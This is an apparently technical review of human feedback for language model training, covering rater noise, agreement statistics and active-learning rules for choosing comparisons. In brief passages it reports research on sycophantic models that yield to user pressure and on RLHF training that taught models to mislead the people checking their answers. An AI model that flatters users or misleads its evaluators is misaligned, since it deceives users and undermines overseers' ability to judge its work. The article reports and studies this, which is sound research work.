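# Active learning and multi-rater aggregation for better human feedback

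## Human feedback and what goes wrong with it

In language model training, human feedback means people's recorded judgements of a model's outputs. A model trained only to predict internet text does not reliably do what its users ask, and for many requests (an engaging story, tactful advice) no program can check whether the answer is good. So developers pay people to compare the model's outputs, then adjust the model towards the kind of output that people chose. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to give such judgements, although these companies had the strongest AI models and could have used them instead.

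Human judgements cost money, and the raters who give them contradict one another and sometimes themselves. Active learning and aggregation are two ways to get better feedback for the same money. Active learning uses a formula to pick the cases that people judge, and aggregation combines several people's judgements of one case into a single result.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to score with a hand-written formula.

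*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which are two responses to one prompt with a rater's judgment of which is better, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the response. Finally, the language model being trained, known as the policy, generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the policy to raise its scores. A penalty kept the policy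 close to its starting point, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

A rater says "A is better", and the reward model has to turn many such choices into numbers. For that it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

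P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the result, so a reward is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

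Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices more likely. Each label records one judgement on one case, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. When the model already has the order right, a mistaken label causes a correction almost three times as large as a correct label does. Label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the rater would say on careful reflection or from a known right answer, therefore does more damage than its share of the data suggests.

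Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. They started from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against drift gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled, where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a reward for each response:

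r(A) = β × log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to response A, and π_ref(A) is the probability under the starting policy. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term, which would take a great deal of computation, cancels, leaving a penalty on the policy itself. With β at 0.5, a policy that has made the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely, has an implied reward difference of 1, so it gives the rater's choice a 73% probability. This method, DPO, is simpler to run than the three-step procedure, but it doesn't protect against bad labels, which now affect the policy directly.

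### Four faults

Labels go wrong, or conflict, for different reasons, and extra raters help with only some of them.

A random slip, such as a missed error or a hurried click, is a choice that the same rater might well not repeat. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the case. Under that assumption, a reward difference of 1 gives a 71% chance of preference instead of 73%, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. Real raters can be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own judgements after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and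 a few people may have changed their minds rather than slipped.

Adding raters helps correct careless mistakes, because independent mistakes seldom coincide. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single raters agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been fully independent and the researchers' choices always right, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. Either the researchers also made mistakes, which is likely, or the raters' mistakes partly coincided.

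The second fault is a bias specific to one rater, who may always favour bulleted lists or understand the question differently from everyone else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same rater twice won't reveal the bias, because the answers will be consistent, but comparing raters can. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs. One of them agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five, and the researchers dropped that person's labels. With several raters per case, the others will usually outvote a biased one, and more refined methods weight each rater's votes by estimated reliability. The size of the problem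 depends on the pool of raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, so only a small part of what the models learned was specific to their own raters.

Adding raters does not correct a bias they all share, and it can make the label wrong more often while making it look more trustworthy. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the more flattering of two responses even though it is the worse one, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time.

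Flattery is the best-studied candidate. In the two experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the responses of a sycophantic model, one that agrees with its user too readily, about 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user pressed it to change its answers. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the versions, and they rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Approval is therefore a poor guide to which assistant will hold to a correct answer, although the result does not show that people prefer false answers,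 since the participants were not judging the factual questions.

The ordinary preference data used to train reward models contain less of this bias than such experiments might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user in three large sets of human choices. The preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair more often than the less agreeable, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets, and agreement was often warranted because the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, but fell to minus 2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse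 values. A "shared" bias is therefore specific to a pool of raters and the question they are answering, and changing either may help more than adding raters to the same pool.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that human preference data are also biased towards longer responses, and that training greatly amplifies a slight bias. Training can also make raters' mistakes more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people checking a model's answers misjudged 42.9% of them before the model was trained on human feedback and 58.5% afterwards, although the answers had not improved.

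Finally, raters may differ in taste or values, and then nobody has made a mistake. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs people spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. More raters measure such a split more precisely but do not make it go away, and a majority vote hides it: a 55 to 45 division and a unanimous one come out as the same label. (Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every label has a stable preference behind it at all.)

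### How often raters agree

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that raters usually agree 60% to 75% of the time. Newer figures mostly fall in or near that range. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs was nearly 80%.

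How often raters agree depends heavily on how close the two responses are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. The last figure suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversight, though some researchers may have simply given way in discussion.

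If each rater independently picks the better response with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 71.4% then means that each rater is right about 83% of the time, so about 17% of the labels are wrong, not 29%. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. Under these simple assumptions the ceiling is higher, because a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

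Raw agreement also flatters raters who agree by luck. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all preference pairs. With four responses to choose from they would agree only a quarter of the time, which makes the 60% agreement on four-way choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) better than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

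| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Had they chosen blindly but with the same leanings, both would have picked A in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

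κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) explains that kappa runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study averaged 0.412 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, which by convention counts as moderate agreement. Agreement was highest on law (0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348), as one would expect if taste plays a larger part in the arts.

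Kappa can also mislead when raters accept almost every item. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. With so few rejections, nobody can tell whether the two raters would reject the same items.

Published kappas also depend on how the labels were filtered beforehand. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels per case that agreed best and discarded cases where even those differed widely. For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 on individual raters' labels. The two datasets recorded preferences differently, so filtering may not explain the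 whole gap, but 0.890 does not estimate how well two raters agree before filtering. The treatment of ties also matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements were between a rater who chose a tie and one who picked a side. Where both raters picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement among raters and a shortage of labels both limit what a reward model can predict, but they have different remedies. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is the part that more labels would remove. For example, a reward model trained on questions about cooking and travel may predict a near-50% chance that raters prefer one answer about tax law over another, because its training data included no such comparisons. A few hundred labels on tax questions would sharpen the prediction. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however many labels are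 collected, because raters differ or the two responses are equally good. If the public is evenly split between a funny wedding toast and a solemn one, more labels would not change the correct prediction of 50%.

Both cases produce the same 50%, so the prediction alone does not show where a new label would help. Melo and colleagues separately estimate the reducible part of the uncertainty, which is how much one more label should reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. A selection rule, the formula that decides which cases people label next, can use that estimate. Neither measure detects a bias that the labellers share. For example, a reward model trained on thousands of labels that favour long answers will predict the next such label with confidence.

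A team collecting feedback can apply three remedies. It first chooses which cases to have labelled, so that it doesn't pay for answers the model can already predict. It then decides how many raters should see each case and how to combine their votes. Combining votes can cancel out careless mistakes and the biases of individual raters, but it can also erase real differences of taste, depending on the method. Finally, the team filters out irrelevant or misleading feedback. A bias that raters share is the hardest problem to catch at this stage, because they agree with one another and comparing their answers doesn't reveal it.

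## Measuring which cases a model is uncertain about

Active learning tries to avoid paying for answers that the reward model can already predict. It has to pick out the useful cases before anyone has labelled them, so it relies on measures of the model's uncertainty.

### The active learning loop

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set out the procedure as a loop. In practice it has five steps:

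1. Raters label a small set of cases, usually a random one. These are the seed labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on the labels it has.
3. A selection rule uses the model to score every case in the pool of unlabelled cases.
4. Raters label a batch of the highest-scoring cases.
5. The team adds the new labels to the old ones, retrains the model and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out.

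Melo and colleagues, for example, started with 320 labels and a pool of about 92,000 preference pairs, and added 320 labels in each of 75 rounds. They retrained the reward model from scratch each round so that one round's choices would have less influence on the next.

Building the pool takes little effort, because a model writes the responses and nobody has to judge them. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round, with ten responses to each. Ten responses make 45 possible pairs, so each round had 22,500 possible comparisons, and raters would see at most 1,000 of them.

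A fresh pool matters most when the policy is still learning, because its outputs keep changing. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In place of human raters, they used a program that compared true game scores. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally over and over.

### Four ways to score a case

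The simplest score is the entropy of the predicted preference. If p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.29 bits at p = 0.95, and 0 when the model is certain, so choosing the cases with the highest entropy means choosing those with predictions closest to 0.5. This method needs only one reward model and almost no extra computation, but it does not distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

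To tell them apart, a team can train several reward models on the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different random sample of the labels. Such a group is an ensemble. Where the labels settle the matter, the members make similar predictions. Elsewhere each member extrapolates in its own way. With K members predicting p₁ to p_K, and p̄ as their average, one measure of disagreement is the variance:

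V = (1/K) × Σ (p_k − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. In tests where a program supplied the labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, the rule gave worse results than random selection in some tasks. Gleave and Irving, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), counted improvements in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation. They thought that one should ideally choose a comparison by the expected value of the information in the answer, and they left that to later work.

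Expected information gain comes closer to that ideal. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

IG = H(p̄) − (1/K) × Σ H(p_k)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if one knew which member was right. The difference is the reducible part, which is how much one more label should, on average, narrow down the choice between the members. Researchers often call the rule BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and Melo and colleagues trace the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician D. V. Lindley.

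Two preference pairs show what the subtraction does. Both have an average prediction of 0.5.

| | First pair: every member predicts 0.5 | Second pair: half predict 0.95, half 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Variance | 0 | 0.20 |

Entropy ranks the two pairs equally, but a label on the first pair gives the ensemble no information, because every member assigned both answers equal probability. A label on the second pair is strong evidence that half the members are wrong.

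This difference matters more when raters are noisy. Where people split evenly, the prediction stays at 0.5, so a rule based on entropy keeps selecting the same kind of pair for labeling. Gleave and Irving point out that in many other datasets the noise is about the same for every case, so ranking by total uncertainty gives much the same order as ranking by the reducible part. In preference data the noise varies a great deal from pair to pair, and it is often large enough to obscure the reducible part. Melo and colleagues tested this on stored human labels by replacing reducible uncertainty with total uncertainty in their own selection rule, and the resulting reward model was much worse for the same number of labels.

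Noise also lowers the information gain where the members do disagree. If half of them predict 0.7 and half 0.3, the gain is only 0.12 bits, since one answer from an unreliable source is weak evidence about which half is right. Variance and information gain usually, but not always, rank cases the same way. Two members predicting 0.6 and 0.4 have the same variance as two predicting 0.99 and 0.79, but the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. The second pair has the higher gain because a rater might pick the response that one member gave a 1% chance and the other a 21% chance, which would be strong evidence about which member to trust.

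Fisher information comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to take. A neural reward model usually ends in a simple step: the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, or features, and the final layer adds them up with a weight on each. Let x be the difference between the features of the two responses. The information that a set of labels carries about the weights is then

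I = Σ p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

where x xᵀ is the table of all products of the entries of x. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a lopsided comparison counts for about a fifth as much as an even one. Shen and colleagues liken such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about either. The other factor grows with the difference between the two responses.

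The two factors can conflict. Suppose a model has one feature with weight 1, so the difference x in that feature between two responses is also their difference in reward. A nearly even pair with x = 0.2 carries 0.01 units of information. A pair with x = 2.4, where the model gives the better response a 92% chance, carries 0.44, and a pair with x = 5 carries 0.17. Choosing by entropy would select the first pair, which is the least informative of the three. With many features, two responses can differ greatly and still have equal rewards, and those comparisons are the most informative.

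For a real model I is a large matrix, and a selection rule needs a single number. D-optimal design uses the determinant: the larger it is, the smaller the range of weights that still fit the labels. Shen and colleagues also tried a "past-aware" version, which adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant. In that version, one more pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by

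log(1 + p(1 − p) × v)

where v is the variance of the model's current estimate of the reward difference. If earlier labels have already fixed that difference, v is close to zero and the pair scores close to zero, even at p = 0.5. So the past-aware rule separates the two pairs in the table much as information gain does, whereas the factor p(1 − p) alone, computed from the average prediction, is 0.25 for both.

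### Estimating uncertainty in a large model

Measuring disagreement or information gain requires a set of plausible reward models. Training even five copies of a network with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute, and the copies may be too similar to be useful. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned whole copies of one pre-trained language model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new random final layer and its own random sample of the labels. They then trained another model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, the best they found, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model remain too similar.

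A poor uncertainty estimate can lead to bad selections in two ways. If all the ensemble members share a mistake, they agree, and the selection rule passes over the cases that would correct it. If their disagreement mostly reflects their random starting points, the ranking is close to random, and the team does a lot of computation for a selection little better than a random draw. When Gleave and Irving let their ensemble choose 4,096 pairs that already had human labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

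Most later work avoids fine-tuning whole copies of the language model. A single frozen model turns each prompt and response into features once, and the team stores these and trains several small networks on them. Melo and colleagues built their ensemble this way, so they could use language models of up to 140 billion parameters with a single GPU for the reward models. Training usually penalizes each small network for moving far from its own random starting point, because otherwise the members grow alike. The rewards also need a common zero. Only reward differences count in the Bradley-Terry model, so two members that predict the same rater preferences can still give rewards ten points apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, pulls every member's rewards towards zero to fix this, and notes that practitioners often overlook the problem. Measuring disagreement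 on preference probabilities, as information gain does, also avoids it.

An epistemic neural network generalizes the ensemble by taking an extra random input, the epistemic index, along with the prompt and response. Different values of the index give different rewards for the same response, and the spread of those rewards is the estimate of reducible uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which the index picks a member. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an ordinary ensemble of ten small networks on top of the frozen features of Google's Gemini Nano. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the epinet, a small add-on that can supplement a large pre-trained network, and reported that it outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks with far less computation.

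Osband and colleagues judge these networks by their joint predictions, meaning predictions of several labels at once. Joint predictions can distinguish the pairs in the table, which get the same single prediction. If two raters label the first pair, the ensemble's probability that both choose A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the second pair, it is the average of 0.95² and 0.05², or about 0.45. It is higher because if one rater chooses A, the members predicting 0.95 are probably right, so the next rater will probably choose A too. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained an epistemic network and an ordinary reward model on 40,000 labels from a simulated rater. The two predicted single labels about equally well, but the epistemic network was much better at predicting two together.

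They also show how the estimate helps on one prompt, where the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points in training the epistemic network predicted the wrong preference, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and it later corrected the error. A system that chose its comparisons without an uncertainty estimate settled on the wrong response. This is only one prompt, but it shows the mechanism clearly. More recent systems also use epistemic networks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one because a standard reward model gives a single score without indicating how reliable it is, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates one continually as new choices arrive.

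Another approach keeps one reward model and tracks a probability distribution over its parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, would have a trillion entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes this manageable with a method called PreferenceEKF. The method first trains the network briefly on a small warm-up set, records how its parameters move, and extracts 200 main directions of movement. It then describes the network by its position along those directions, which shrinks the matrix to 200 by 200. An extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, treats each label as a reading. It compares the label with the Bradley-Terry prediction, then shifts the estimated position and narrows the uncertainty,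 without going back to old labels. To score a case, the method draws 100 positions from the distribution, turns each into a full reward model, and computes the information gain across them.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. A program supplied the labels, using the true reward and Bradley-Terry noise. Overall, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels as well as or better than four rival methods, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Information gain was the only score that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods; disagreement and entropy did worse with some of them. This is useful evidence for information gain, but the reward models had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether PreferenceEKF would work for reward models the size of a large language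 model. PreferenceEKF also assumes that the plausible parameters form a single peak, which suits one rater better than many. With labels from a crowd of people, none of the methods predicted well.

*RewardUQ* suggests that the choice of method may matter less than the choice of starting model. It compares four methods: small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the whole language model, a technique that switches off random parts of the network, and a single linear layer with a formula for its uncertainty, built from the same feature differences as the Fisher information. No method was consistently the best. The small networks and the linear layer, which both use frozen features, did much better when those features came from a model already fine-tuned as a reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the other two methods.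 However, the fine-tuned starting models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, and a team working in a new field may have nothing comparable. The study measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates but not how many labels a better estimate would save.

### Why a batch fills up with near-duplicates

These scores would work best if the team retrained the model after every label. In practice, many raters work in parallel and retraining takes time, so a team sends out hundreds of cases together. But each case is scored as if it were the only one going to the raters. If one question about tax law scores highly, twenty similar questions score almost as highly and all of them go into the batch, though labeling one or two might have resolved the model's uncertainty about the rest.

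The second pair in the table shows the size of the loss. One label on it provides 0.71 bits. A second label on an identical pair adds only 0.17 bits, because the first has already mostly shown which half of the ensemble is right. A rule that scores cases separately assigns 0.71 bits to each, for a total of 1.43 bits, when the true total is 0.88. One could score whole batches instead, but a pool of 92,000 has far too many possible batches of 320 to score them all, and even step-by-step approximations are slow.

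Melo and colleagues measured the problem on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their pool covered only about 14,000 distinct posts, so many pairs of summaries were for the same post. When they selected pairs by information gain alone, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct.

Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety. With the settings they used, the score of a pair is

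U + β × [log D − ψ(n + 1)]

U is the information gain. D is twice the distance from the pair's prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, measured in the language model's features. It is large for an unusual prompt. The number of prompts already chosen that are closer than that neighbour is n, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. β is the weight given to variety relative to uncertainty, and is set to 0.01.

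The bracket depends only on prompts, not labels, so the algorithm can update n after every pick while it is still filling the batch. Each pick immediately makes the algorithm less likely to choose similar prompts, without retraining. The variety term has the most influence in early rounds, when nearly everything is new, and fades as the unusual prompts run out. Because the bracket ignores responses, a second pair of responses to the same prompt counts as a duplicate, even if they are quite different from the first two.

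All the labels in the experiment were stored human judgements from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with 92,858 comparisons for the seed labels and pool, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict the test labels equally well. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. Information gain alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, but it helped on the news summaries. With larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection, while information gain alone still gave no reduction. Removing either half of BAL-PM's score made the results worse.

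So variety seems to have made information gain work here, but a lack of variety may not explain the earlier failure on the same data. Gleave and Irving drew 16 random candidates for each label and kept the best one, which already limits duplication, so their poor uncertainty estimate is the more likely cause.

The 33% also doesn't count the validation labels, which Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to choose β and the other settings of the variety term. A team starting from scratch wouldn't have 33,083 spare labels, and would have to borrow settings from elsewhere or pay for a validation set. Melo and colleagues also warn that the variety term may favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered in the feature space.

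Shen and colleagues' rule needs no separate term for variety because the determinant already favors varied batches. Suppose a model has two features, and two pairs both differ only in the first, by 1, with p = 0.5. Together they give 0.5 units of information about the first weight and none about the second, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If one pair instead differs in the first feature and the other in the second, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A batch of near-duplicates therefore scores badly.

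Finding the batch with the largest determinant is again too slow, so they start from the whole pool and calculate, for each pair, how fast the determinant would fall if that pair counted slightly less. They then take the pairs with the steepest fall. This is quick enough to choose comparisons while a user waits, but it loses part of the advantage because it again scores pairs one at a time. Pairs that resemble many others in the pool score low because each is replaceable, but two unusual pairs that resemble each other can still both score high and enter the batch together.

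Their experiment compared eight selection rules, using features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models served as AI judges and supplied every label. The training set had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each, and the test set had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how closely the new reward model's ranking of the test responses matched the AI judge's, and how highly the judge scored the new model's top-ranked response. The two D-optimal rules did best overall and varied less between runs than the others, which included entropy and a batch version of information gain.

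Batch sizes ranged from 125 to 1,000, and the D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent small batches are practical as long as the raters can keep up. Shen and colleagues present their results as curves and don't give a percentage of labels saved that could be compared with the 33% for BAL-PM. Their experiment measured how quickly a model learned to imitate an AI judge, which is probably easier than imitating a group of people who disagree with one another. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a further design rule, with a guarantee on the number of labels needed that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

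### Uncertainty about the wrong responses

Choosing which cases to label by their reducible uncertainty can waste labels, even if that uncertainty is measured perfectly, because some of a reward model's uncertainty makes no difference to the policy. If two responses are both clearly poor, a label may show which is worse, but it does little to improve a policy that would never produce either one.

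Dwaracherla and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment where Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt and a selection rule picked two of them for comparison. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. One rule, infomax, chose the two responses for which the epistemic network's predicted preference varied most. The other, double Thompson sampling, drew one value of the epistemic index and chose the response with the highest reward under it. It then drew new values until a different response had the highest reward, so both choices had some chance of being the best of the 100.

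Infomax did very well in the early rounds, when almost any information helped. Later it fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept refining its estimates for responses it had already found to be poor.

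## Whether choosing cases beats picking them at random

Tests disagree on whether rules like infomax and double Thompson sampling beat picking cases at random. Random selection is hard to improve on because it needs no uncertainty estimate and almost no computation, and it already gives a varied batch. Two tests report a tenfold reduction in labels, though one of them changed more than the choice of cases, and another found no consistent reduction. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who or what supplied the labels and in what each team trained with them.

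### Tenfold savings with a simulated rater

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their rules with the usual practice of random selection, in which the language model writes two responses and the rater compares them. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of random selection with 30,000, and its advantage grew with the number of labels. A simpler rule, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty, also beat random selection but did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

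When given the same pair twice, the simulated rater produced the same label only 62% of the time on average, about as often as a rater who picks one of the two responses three times in four. The researchers treat it as a stand-in for a pool of people who differ, and 62% is within the usual range of agreement between real raters. But each label was a random Bradley-Terry draw around one fixed reward, so the pool contained no groups with opposite tastes. The simulator also scored the final responses, so a reward model that had learned the simulator's quirks would do well, and a test with real people might show a smaller gain.

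For each test prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the system returned the one with the highest predicted reward. The team did this instead of training a policy, which matters when comparing the result with later ones.

Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, did train a policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It again supplied both the labels and the final win rates. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

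In offline training, the original policy writes all the responses, and the team trains the reward model and then the policy only after collecting every label. The new method differs in two main ways. It updates both models after every batch of 64 labels, so later comparisons come from an improved policy. It also chooses which responses to compare. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares the two whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

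To separate the effects of the two changes, the team also ran a version that updates the models in the same way but sends the rater two of the 16 responses picked at random. This version did much better than offline training, and the full method did better still. The researchers show the results as curves and give no figure for how much each change contributed, so the tenfold saving shouldn't be credited to the choice of cases alone. Online updating also required adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply.

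One example shows how choosing the pair can help. A prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. Of all the pairs among the 16 responses, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the least uncertainty, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the most. A label on the first pair reveals nothing about which answer people think is right. Random selection uses some of the labels on pairs like the first, especially when a single policy writes all the responses and often repeats itself.

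The researchers also project a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels doing the work of 1 billion. That figure is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times more than their offline method received. They fitted a formula to each method's win rate w after n labels, adjusting a and b to match the observed results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

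The saving can grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million only if the new method's b is about 2.2 times that of offline training. Doubling the new method's labels would then have the same effect as multiplying the offline labels by 4.5, at every scale. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps climbing towards 100%, but in the 2024 experiment every method's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models.

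### Pairs with a large gap in quality

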